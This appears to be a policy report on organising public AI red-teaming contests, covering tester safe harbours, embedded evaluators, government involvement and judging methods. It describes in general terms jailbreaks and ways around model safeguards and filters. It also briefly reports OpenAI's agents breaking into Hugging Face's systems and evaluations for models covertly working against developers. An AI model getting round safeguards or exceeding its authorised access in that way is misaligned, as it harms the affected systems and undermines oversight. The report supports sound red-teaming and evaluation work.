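A duty to reply places little burden on model owners, provided they can dispute a finding without admitting fault. It does not ensure that they make the repairs they promise.

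### The legal position of good-faith testers

Participants who follow an event's rules have the model owner's permission to test, which someone testing a chatbot at home with equally good intentions usually lacks. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading developers prohibited much of this independent testing, so a company could close a tester's account or sue.

Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, or access beyond what the owner authorised, although lawyers are unsure how this applies to attacks on an AI model. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical protections for copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are also crimes.

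The harm to AI researchers that Longpre and colleagues document is mainly account suspension. They know of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced other people's work. The paper acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who chose to do such testing, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start. The paper also says that researchers may study milder failures because these are less likely to get them into trouble.

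Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It treats their work as authorised under computer fraud law and makes no claim under copyright law. In a technical safe harbour, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, offers an appeal, and reinstates anyone it suspended by mistake. In return, testers stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for the agreed time, and stop if they find other people's data.

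One worry is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Under the paper's proposal, protection depends on how people behaved, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules has no protection. This works well for lawsuits but less well for decisions about accounts, because a company has to decide what to do about a suspicious account while the activity is still going on. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

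Their most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith, because testers can hardly rely on a promise that the company may withdraw whenever a finding embarrasses it. In March 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

A company's safe harbour also cannot protect testers from criminal prosecution, and in some countries generating certain images can be illegal, even for a test. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy is not law. The sample promises in the paper are also written for US law, so an organiser with participants in nine countries needs further legal advice.

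### What companies and platforms had promised by 2026

Most company promises still concerned traditional security. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". OpenAI's bug bounty invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. Getting a chatbot to insult an ethnic group exposes a failure that may not fit any of these categories. In 2024, after reading a draft of the Longpre paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though some ambiguity remained about which activities it covered.

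The bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) made a broader offer on January 20, 2026, when it announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to protect researchers who study flaws in AI systems, including AI safety researchers who study unintended behaviour and outputs. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that it builds on a safe harbour for ordinary software that HackerOne introduced in 2022.

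HackerOne can't give up another company's right to sue, so testers should check whether the developer has adopted the terms. Disputes over whether a researcher acted in good faith may also be hard to settle. Under HackerOne's general safe harbour, the company and the researcher should look to common practice in security research, which is fairer than letting the company decide. But AI red teaming has few settled practices, and Longpre and colleagues found that researchers did not agree on whether to warn a company before publishing.

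An organiser can put safe-harbour wording into its own agreement and extend the protection for a few weeks after the event. Many participants will later check whether their best finding also works on the public product, and without the extension the event's permission would not cover that testing.

### Four conditions applied to a public contest

In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) sets out four conditions for effective outside scrutiny: sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. IAPS proposed them mainly for powerful models that people could also use to cause serious harm, but they are a useful check on any company-run event. Gray Swan's 2025 contest on AI agents meets some of them better than others.

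Contestants had broad access, with a month in which they could test many models. But a contestant attacks a system from outside and cannot see how the developer trained it or what the developer's monitoring has recorded.

The contest's independence is harder to assess. The UK's AI Security Institute took part, which counts in its favour. However, Gray Swan hosted the contest and reported its results, and a company that hosts such contests benefits from impressive numbers. An outside body could reassure readers by re-judging a random sample of a few hundred successful attacks.

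The prizes rewarded one type of expertise, skill at making models misbehave. Contestants worked from a list of behaviours and did not need to know which failures would matter most in a hospital or a law firm. They had plenty of time but little pay.

The contest therefore provides good evidence about how well the models resist skilled attackers on a fixed list of tasks. It provides much less evidence about how the companies manage risk, because contestants had no way to examine that.

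### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can examine training, internal records and safety practices, which participants in a public event never see.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can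 require redactions in narrow categories. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the removed material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists four things evaluators need. The first two are expertise and independence, and the others, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), are sufficient access and freedom to publish. IAPS's list has resources instead of freedom to publish, and an evaluator plainly needs both. So far, only METR has this level of access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

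These terms were negotiated. Reuters reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Organisers of public events should therefore not treat a company's first draft as final.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

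- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six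 weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI include a safeguard that other evaluators could adopt. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

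Deep access is of little use without enough time to use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with a total of six days on site. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If each member works 160 hours a month, the team will spend 3,840 hours there, about twice the total spent by the more than 2,200 participants at DEF CON 31. They can use this time to find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developers, which no contestant could do in an afternoon. But a team of six is unlikely to include someone who would notice that a model has misunderstood a Thai idiom about older women.

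## Defining what government agencies do

Government agencies have taken part in most of the large public red-teaming events, but "government-backed" can mean that an official announced the event or that an agency wrote the tasks and controlled the report. An agency can do six things: lend authority, co-organise, supply the risk taxonomy, analyse or receive the data, publish the results, and regulate. Each gives the event something the organiser would struggle to provide alone, but also makes the event dependent on the agency.

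### The six functions

Government support makes it easier to persuade rival companies to let outsiders attack their models. The Biden White House backed the 2023 event at DEF CON by announcing it in May, when the president and vice president met leading developers. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy then advised the organisers on the design of the challenge, according to Mislove, who worked there. However, officials who have announced an event also want it to succeed. Mislove wrote in late August that the event had shown external red teaming to be an effective way to identify new AI risks, although the results were still being analysed. Government support can also end with an election. Mislove's article is now in an archive of the Biden White House, and President Trump has revoked the executive order that followed the event.

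A co-organiser does part of the work itself. Singapore's IMDA brought in partner institutes from eight other countries for its 2024 challenge and held a second one 14 months later. A small nonprofit could hardly have done this alone. Kennedy and colleagues add that the first challenge produced data for new tools such as benchmarks, and that Singapore's government is working on the gaps it revealed. An agency this influential can also direct an event towards its own priorities, and it has an interest in making the event look good. One of the paper's co-authors works for IMDA, so this favourable account comes from the people who ran the challenge.

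A public risk taxonomy saves the organiser months of work and lets it compare findings with those of other events. The CAMLIS exercise used NIST's AI 600-1 in this way. But the agency can change its categories. In July 2025, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its coming work, and AI 600-1 may change with it. If participants file 40 findings under harmful bias this year and the category is gone next year, the organiser could not tell from the absence of such findings whether the systems had improved.

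An agency can also provide analysts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the US centre helped devise the method for analysing a competition hosted by Gray Swan and will receive data from the event, including the attack strategies participants submitted. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its security tests and advise on the design of future competitions. Gray Swan (2025) announced that CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had become a co-judge of an earlier competition. A company will find it harder to dismiss a finding that a government judge has accepted.

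The organiser loses some control over the data in return. Once an agency has a copy, the organiser may have no say over who else in government sees it. Some participants would be glad to help their government test AI systems, but others would object to giving it a collection of working attacks. Participants can only choose if the organiser tells them about the agency's access before they enter.

CAISI also published the competition's main findings on its website. When an agency publishes findings, it gives them an authority that a host that sells contests cannot, and officials are more likely to read them. However, the organiser then depends on the agency being willing to publish, which was a problem for the CAMLIS exercise.

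An agency with legal powers can do more than ask a company to fix the problems that testers find. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system for people who were not "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. The restriction came after some of Anthropic's partners reported ways around the developer's controls, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Those reports did not come from a public event, but findings from one could have the same effect. A model owner that expects this may refuse to take part or may offer an older model. A similar restriction imposed partway through an international event like Singapore's challenge would also bar most of the testers from the model.

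AI companies probably find it easier to cooperate with NIST because it has no power to regulate them. An agency that does have this power should tell model owners before the event whether it may use the findings against them.

### The unpublished CAMLIS report

The CAMLIS exercise ended on 26 October 2024. A report on the exercise was finished near the end of the Biden administration, but NIST did not publish it. The public learned of its main findings, including the 139 ways around safeguards, only when WIRED reported them in August 2025.

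According to The Decoder, several unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings went unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department, which oversees it, commented.

Caution about the next administration is a plausible explanation for why the report was not published. The exercise ended only 86 days before President Trump's inauguration, and the Action Plan later confirmed that his administration disliked some of the subjects in NIST's framework. But this explanation rests on anonymous sources. One of them, a former NIST employee, said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. Caution about the next administration therefore cannot be the only reason. Slow internal approval may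 have delayed the report until there was no time left to publish it.

The sources' explanation also covers only the months before the inauguration. The new administration could have released the report at any time afterwards. One anonymous participant suspects that resistance to DEI topics prevented its release. Another theory is that the government had turned its attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. Nobody with knowledge of the decision has confirmed either theory.

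Whatever the reason, the red teamers had spent days on work that few people could use. Other companies could not check their own similar products for the same failures, and people commenting on the revision of NIST's framework did not have the participants' assessment of AI 600-1.

### What an undisclosed partner costs

It is not certain which agency was responsible for the CAMLIS exercise. Kennedy and colleagues write that Humane Intelligence organised it with "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The Decoder, following WIRED, places the exercise within NIST's ARIA programme. The organisers' paper names ARIA as the partner for the online qualifier, and its acknowledgements thank "our colleagues at NIST" alongside the CAMLIS red team. NIST is therefore the obvious candidate, but the paper does not confirm this, and a second agency may have been involved.

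An agency may have good reasons to stay anonymous. If it works on national security, naming it could reveal which systems it plans to use. In 2025 the organisers may also have wanted to protect officials from political trouble.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot hold the partner to account. A journalist requesting the report under the US Freedom of Information Act must send the request to the agency that holds it. A member of Congress who wants to know why the report never appeared must know whom to ask. Participants cannot find out who received their work.

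Anonymity also hides conflicts of interest. If the partner was NIST, the same agency wrote the taxonomy, helped to organise the event that tested it and controlled whether its own version of the results appeared. The participants' reported complaints about vague categories were criticism of NIST's work. This does not mean that NIST held the report back for that reason, and none of WIRED's sources seems to have suggested it, but readers can only consider the possibility if they know who the partner was.

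An organiser can accept an anonymous agency that provides only money or a room, as long as the organiser discloses that such a partner exists. It should turn down an anonymous agency that wants to influence the tasks, the judging or the report.

### The hackathon in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's Action Plan also recommends a form of outside testing. In an "AI hackathon initiative", talented people from American universities would look for security weaknesses in AI systems and examine how transparent and effective the systems are, as well as their "use control". The plan does not define "use control", but it presumably means limits on who can use a system and for what.

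Commentators read this recommendation differently. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* took it as a plan to crowdsource vulnerability testing. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, described it as openly inviting outside experts to attack the agencies' systems without damaging them, and gave the example of "Hack the Pentagon", a competition that the Defense Department started in the last year of the Obama administration. The American Institute of Physics listed the hackathon among programmes to train the AI workforce.

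These readings lead to different events. Crowdsourced testing of commercial models would need the companies' consent, as at DEF CON. In an event like Hack the Pentagon, the government would own the targets and could decide alone what people may attack. A training programme would need easy tasks and teachers. The wording also limits recruitment to academia, which would exclude most practising lawyers, nurses and translators, and the community organisations that took part at DEF CON.

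There was still no public sign of the hackathon by late 2026. In March, NIST presented the Action Plan items it was working on and did not include the hackathon, although the plan names CAISI as one of the coordinators. The only hackathons in the presentation were for NIST staff learning to use AI tools. In August, the Wilson Center checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the remaining 33 from public information. Its discussion does not mention the hackathon. Agencies may have planned or even held one privately, but that would provide none of the public evidence that makes such events useful.

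By contrast, another recommendation in the plan has led to a programme. It was for the defence research agency DARPA to lead work on AI interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), control and resistance to attack. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, has since announced AI Forge, a joint programme with DARPA that also involves CAISI. It will fund university-led projects on 15 research challenges, within a nonprofit-administered forum of universities, companies and government agencies. AI Forge may produce better ways to test AI systems, but its announcement does not mention a contest or any role for the general public.

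The recommended research programme had a leader, but the plan names none for the hackathon. Under the plan, the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners "should coordinate" the event, with no date or source of funding specified. This may not be why nothing has appeared, but an organiser with several public partners can avoid the same problem by putting one of them in charge.

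### Closed government testing

The US government has greatly expanded the testing it does out of public view. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST announced at the time that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

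These testers have far deeper access than participants in a public event. NIST's March presentation lists privileged access to models before and after release, and a waiver of the companies' terms of service so that CAISI can try to break the safeguards. Independent researchers have asked for similar protection for years. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none at all.

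Suppose a model can write working malicious software, but a filter blocks requests for it. Government testers can turn the filter off to find out how dangerous the model would be if someone got past it. Participants in a public event usually test with the filter on, which shows whether ordinary people can get past it. The developer needs both results, but a responsible organiser would not give 500 strangers the unfiltered model.

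Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge. CAISI leads the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies whose work includes nuclear, chemical and biological security. Its first members included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and ten Department of Energy national laboratories, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Someone who designs defences against nerve agents can tell whether a model's answer would help an attacker, but most participants in a public event could not. The organiser should not publish such an answer even if participants could judge it.

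The public learns much less from this work. Under the agreements, CAISI shares its results with the companies confidentially. Outsiders know that it has done more than 40 evaluations, but not what most of them found or whether the companies fixed the problems. The published evaluations that the Wilson Center lists cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (assessed jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute). All three are Chinese models, so these reports don't help someone choosing between two American ones.

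The voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to the most powerful models is even more secretive. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model falls under the scheme. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the standards were still classified in August.

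Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. But if a company announces that its model has been through a government review, customers cannot find out what the review covered or how well the model did. Campus Technology points out that federal influence could turn the voluntary review into an industry standard. Companies might then see less reason to spend time on public events.

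Closed testing also depends on politics. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Action Plan. AIP reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, has suggested that Congress could give the institute "statutory cover" for its long-term work. Without such a law, a later administration could change CAISI's role much as this one has.

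Closed and public testing can support each other. The UK's institute reports flaws to OpenAI privately and has also taken part in Gray Swan's public contests. The organiser of a public event could arrange to send a government institute any finding too dangerous to publish, such as usable instructions for a weapon. The public report should still give the number and general type of these findings.

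### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require a public red-teaming event or to reward a company for joining one. The closest requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act's documentation rules cover both internal and external testing, so a developer can meet this requirement with its own staff. It could cite a public event in its documentation as supporting evidence, but the event would not replace the other evaluations the Act requires. The requirement would not normally apply to a small company that builds an office assistant on someone else's model.

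Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits, which require examining a company's records and procedures. Participants in a red-teaming contest see only how the company's product responds, so an organiser should not tell companies that joining an event will satisfy an audit requirement.

Mislove links the DEF CON event to voluntary commitments that AI developers made to the White House in 2023, which included security testing by independent experts. A company can cite a public event as a way of keeping such a commitment, but nobody can force it to take part.

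The organiser should not overstate the legal benefit to companies. A well-documented event can give a company evidence of testing that it may use elsewhere, especially if the record includes the version tested, the instructions to participants and the failed attempts.

### Safeguards to agree beforehand

A government may change its priorities, but organisers can keep the event's results from depending on those priorities. The organiser and the agency should set out the agency's functions in a written agreement, and the organiser should publish that agreement before recruiting participants.

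| Function | What the agreement should state |
|---|---|
| Lending authority | Which office supports the event and what the organiser may say about that support; no influence over the findings |
| Co-organising | Which decisions each body makes, and who takes over the work if the agency withdraws |
| Supplying the taxonomy | The exact edition, with an archived copy; the right to publish criticism of its categories |
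| Analysing or receiving data | What the agency receives, who else may see it, and what the organiser will tell participants about this |
| Publishing | The date, the time for comments, and the organiser's right to publish alone |
| Regulating | Whether the agency may use findings in enforcement, and how much warning owners will get |

The most important term to agree on is the publication date. The parties should choose it before testing starts, and it should apply whether or not the agency has approved the report. An agency that no longer wants to be named on the report can withdraw its name, and the organiser can then publish under its own. The agency may still ask the organiser to remove specific passages for security reasons, but the report should show where text was removed.

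The organiser should also consider the political calendar when setting the date. If the CAMLIS organisers had given model owners 90 days from the end of the exercise to make repairs, the period would have ended on 24 January 2025, four days after the change of president. A spring event would have left time to publish before the election. If an autumn date is unavoidable, the organiser can publish a short summary within a few weeks that omits details attackers could use, and release the full report after the repairs.

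At least two parties should hold the complete data, including at least one outside government. A university library or research archive is a good choice because it has no commercial or political interest in the findings. Every holder needs the same version, including rejected submissions and the judges' reasons, so that nobody can remove an awkward finding unnoticed.

A copy is of little use without the right to publish from it. A year after the CAMLIS exercise, its organisers presented results at a workshop of the same conference, so they clearly still had at least some of the material. But their published paper does not list the findings or give the number of attempts. The agreement should therefore give each holder of a copy the right to publish an analysis after the agreed date, subject to the same rules on privacy and dangerous details.

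## Running the event and judging submissions

Once the agreements are in place, the organiser has to turn the risk taxonomy into tasks, rehearse the event, keep it running and judge the submissions. It also has to protect participants from disturbing output and protect everyone else from AI systems under test that can act on the internet.

### Tasks and rehearsals

The writer has to turn a category such as "data privacy" into a task that a participant can attempt and a judge can check. For the office assistant, one task could be to make it show an employee a salary from a personnel file she has no right to open. The finding is valid if the figure matches the invented file, but not if the assistant made the figure up or the firm publishes its pay scales. Two people who did not write the task should then judge the same 20 sample answers separately. If they often disagree, the definition needs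 more work. This would expose vague categories, such as those participants reportedly found in AI 600-1, before the event starts.

Rehearsals should include the judging. A software bug prevented any grading at the first trial for the 2023 DEF CON challenge, so AI Village could not test grading until a trial at Howard University in July, a month before the event. In about an hour, participants there generated around 10,000 outputs and a few hundred submissions. Roughly one grader for every five participants was enough to keep up. The organisers concluded that one person can do the triage, a quick first sorting, but that a final grade needs more than one.

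Neither trial prepared the organisers for DEF CON's crowded network. On the first morning, failed logins used up registration codes before the system had created the accounts. The fix put passwords into web addresses, so the passwords ended up in the security logs and the organisers had to delete them. Around noon the network went down for half an hour. A rehearsal at the venue, with the planned number of users, is the best way to find such faults. The organiser should also have an offline task for participants, such as writing up a finding.

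### Records and support

The platform should save every exchange automatically, including failed attempts, with the time, the participant's code and the target's version and settings. At the second challenge, in 2024, the logs covered every prompt and output, so participants could not exaggerate a failure rate by submitting only the failures. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their data.

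Participants at that event had no button for marking an output as acceptable or violative, so they had to explain their ratings in the text of the report. *To Err is AI* calls such a feature the most powerful addition that could be made to the software. The organisers tried automatic scoring instead, but it caused more confusion than it resolved.

An event needs people who can help participants with technical problems, such as a frozen laptop, and with the rules. The 2024 event also had ombudspeople, volunteers who advocated for participants and helped them improve their reports. Organisers should keep this job separate from judging, because a judge who has helped improve a report will find it hard to reject.

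### The second Generative Red Team challenge

The 2023 challenge rewarded single bad outputs, but a language model's answers vary at random, and no sensible developer claims that its model never fails. For 2024, AI Village therefore asked for sets of examples showing that a model tended to produce bad outputs.

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 95% of toxic questions, and a participant finds that it refused only 18 out of 20. A model that meets the claim exactly would do that badly about one time in four. If the participant instead finds 90 refusals out of 100, chance is a much less likely explanation, since a model that meets the claim would do that badly only about 3% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the participant chose the questions before seeing the answers, because anyone can produce a high failure rate by keeping only the questions the model failed to refuse.

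The claims came from the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately made this card too ambitious. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so participants could report bias, which does not fit the usual definition of a security vulnerability. This also met a practical need. A researcher at Hugging Face told Goldman (2024), in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*, that someone who finds such a problem in a small company's model has nowhere to report it except Twitter.

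Participants tested OLMo together with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. Over two days, the 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside. CSET reported that everyone used the Inspect framework, but according to *To Err is AI*, most participants submitted through a simpler web page built by the security company Dreadnode. The organisers had intended that page only as a warm-up.

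Judges asked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. They made the easiest checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They returned most reports to their writers at the first stage, usually because the reports demonstrated one instance of a known type of failure.

DEF CON's hackers were used to ordinary software, where a single working attack proves that a vulnerability exists, so many of them submitted single jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). To keep them interested, the judges introduced two bounties during the first day: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks for the $50 bounty, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks.

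Dustin Farley, who was relatively new to language models, describes the effect of these changes in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. After his first report, the judges asked him to quote the claim he was disputing and compare failure rates. He went to their table to ask what a model card was. He submitted six reports that day, then heard that single jailbreaks no longer paid and that a report needed at least 20 different prompts. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m., but the judges asked for more data. Repeating a prompt shows how reliably it works, but finding out how far the weakness extends requires new prompts. By the second day, he considered 100 different prompts essential.

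Farley won two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and $1,000 for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of all the money paid. One of his reports led the developer to admit in the model card that a certain way of disguising malicious requests cut the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%. His last report failed because he had left out the statistics and had no time to add them. For the next event, he wanted a finished example report, more example categories and more time for judging.

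Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single report. He too began with a jailbreak, and improved it after the judges gave him advice. He was confused by the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw until he talked to an organiser and realised that he should be attacking the model card rather than the model. The card did not mention legal advice, so he asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, and it summarised them. The judges told him that his eight prompts were promising but that he needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. The developer then added a warning that the model might give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified person.

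*To Err is AI* claims that the new wording on legal advice makes responsible users much less likely to repeat earlier incidents in which lawyers submitted invented cases to a court. This seems optimistic, since a warning only helps people who read it, and OLMo could still give the advice. The reports are also supposed to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard, which would be a more substantial result.

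Observers from CSET welcomed the attention to process and rigour as progress. They found automation useful for running a prompt many times, but noted that it cannot determine which failures are worth looking for. Shea-Blymyer was more cautious about the numbers. If a model refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people, someone still has to decide whether the difference warrants changing the model card.

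The panel came from OLMo's developer and an affiliated safety organisation, so the owner was judging findings about its own product, a weakness the organisers did not hide. AI Village had promised that independent experts would settle disputes and that it would publish every report and appeal. These are good safeguards, but *To Err is AI* does not report how many participants appealed or how many of them won.

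While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants did not know this, and many of their findings reflected the setting. The organisers could have discovered the problem by running the model card's tests on the finished target before the event opened.

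### The third challenge

The third challenge, at DEF CON in 2025, offered bounties to participants who showed that an evaluation was wrong or incomplete. If a test of medical advice contained no questions about children, for example, a participant could supply some that the model got wrong. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* explains that the organisers had trusted the evaluations behind the model card in 2024, and that faulty evaluations can give false assurance. It also concedes that developers found it hard to use the findings of the first two events at scale. A developer can add participants' questions to its tests and run them on every later version, which is harder to do with a written report.

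It is unknown whether this worked. The announcement promised an online round about a month later, but there seem to be no published results from either part. In June 2026, AI Village's programme page still listed only the three challenges and no 2026 edition.

### Where judging goes wrong

Unclear rules wasted more of participants' and judges' time in 2024 than anything else. An organiser can prevent much of this by publishing one accepted and one rejected report, with the judges' reasons, and giving participants 15 minutes to judge a third themselves. If the rules have to change during the event, judges should apply the old ones to submissions already in the queue, because participants can accept a stricter standard more easily if it does not invalidate work they have already done.

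Duplicates are hard to define for language models, because two participants can cause the same failure with different words. Judges could treat two submissions as duplicates if both show the model breaking the same rule in the same way and one fix would probably work for both. Judges often can't know what the fix would be, so it is safer to group similar reports than to delete them. *To Err is AI* suggests a public list of successful reports, which would show participants what others had already found. It would also encourage them to copy the attacks, so the list should give only each report's title and category until the event ends.

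Some submissions report a product doing what its owner intended. A tester may be alarmed that the office assistant gives a manager her team's sick days, when the owner built it to do that. The judge should not count this as a violation but should pass it to the owner under a separate label, because the owner's intention may be a mistake. The legal advice in 2024 was a related case, because other OLMo documentation already ruled out such advice but participants had not seen that documentation.

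The judges also had to decide what counts as harmful. This sometimes depended on why a user wanted the information, or on the culture, since a religious image that one country bans may be popular in another. The judges had legal experts to consult, but *To Err is AI* acknowledges that they could judge every submission partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. Nurses and teachers would have sent in more varied reports.

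A panel that lacks expertise may restrict what participants can submit. On the second day in 2024, the judges required all submissions to be in English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This was reasonable in the circumstances, but it excluded the kind of failure that Singapore held its challenges to find. An organiser should list the languages and professions its judges cover before writing the tasks, then recruit more judges or drop the tasks that the panel cannot assess.

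### Double review and appeals

In a double review, two judges assess the same submission without seeing each other's decision. If they disagree, a third decides. The organiser should measure how often the first two agree, because frequent disagreement means that a participant's result depends on who read the submission.

Suppose two judges review 200 submissions. Both accept 90 and both reject 70. Judge A accepts another 25 that B rejects, and B accepts 15 that A rejects. They agree on 160, or 80%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, however. A accepts 57.5% of submissions and B accepts 52.5%, so if each decided at random at those rates, they would still agree about 50.4% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

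kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.504) ÷ (1 − 0.504), or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. There is no agreed pass mark, but at 0.60 a fair number of results still depend on the choice of judge.

Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely when judges reject nearly everything. Suppose two judges reject the same 180 of the 200, accept the same four, and each accept eight that the other rejects. They agree on 92%, but kappa is only about 0.29, because two people who reject almost everything will usually agree by chance. The organiser should report both figures for the whole set and for each category, since a low kappa for bias alone suggests that the definition of bias is the problem.

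High agreement does not mean the judges are right. Two security specialists may both accept an invented employment law as genuine. Pairing judges from different fields will probably lower their agreement, but it should catch more of these errors.

Participants need a way to appeal, even after a double review. The appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision and does not work for the model owner. Participants could have two days after the decision to explain in a few sentences what the judges overlooked. The organiser should publish how many people appealed and how many succeeded. If half the appeals succeed, the organiser should check the other rejections too.

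### How many judges an event needs

A hypothetical event has 60 stations, open eight hours a day for two days. Each station hosts one 50-minute session an hour, which leaves ten minutes to reset it. Participants make two submissions per session, and two judges each spend five minutes on every submission.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 60 stations × 8 hours × 2 days | 960 |
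| Submissions | 960 sessions × 2 | 1,920 |
| Reviews | 1,920 submissions × 2 | 3,840 |
| Judging time | 3,840 reviews × 5 minutes | 320 hours |
| Judges' work | 320 hours ÷ 8 hours a day | 40 judge-days |

The organiser would need 20 judges for both days, assuming they work without a lunch break. If each judge can read carefully for only six hours a day, the number rises to 27. If the first two judges disagree on a fifth of the submissions, third reviews add 32 hours.

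Triage reduces the work considerably. If one person spends a minute on each submission and removes half of them as incomplete or plainly outside the rules, triage takes 32 hours and double review of the remaining 960 takes 160. The total is 192 hours, or 24 judge-days, which 12 judges could cover in two days. That is one judge for every five stations, the same ratio that worked at Howard University. But the tasks there allowed only one prompt, and a conversation with ten turns takes longer to read.

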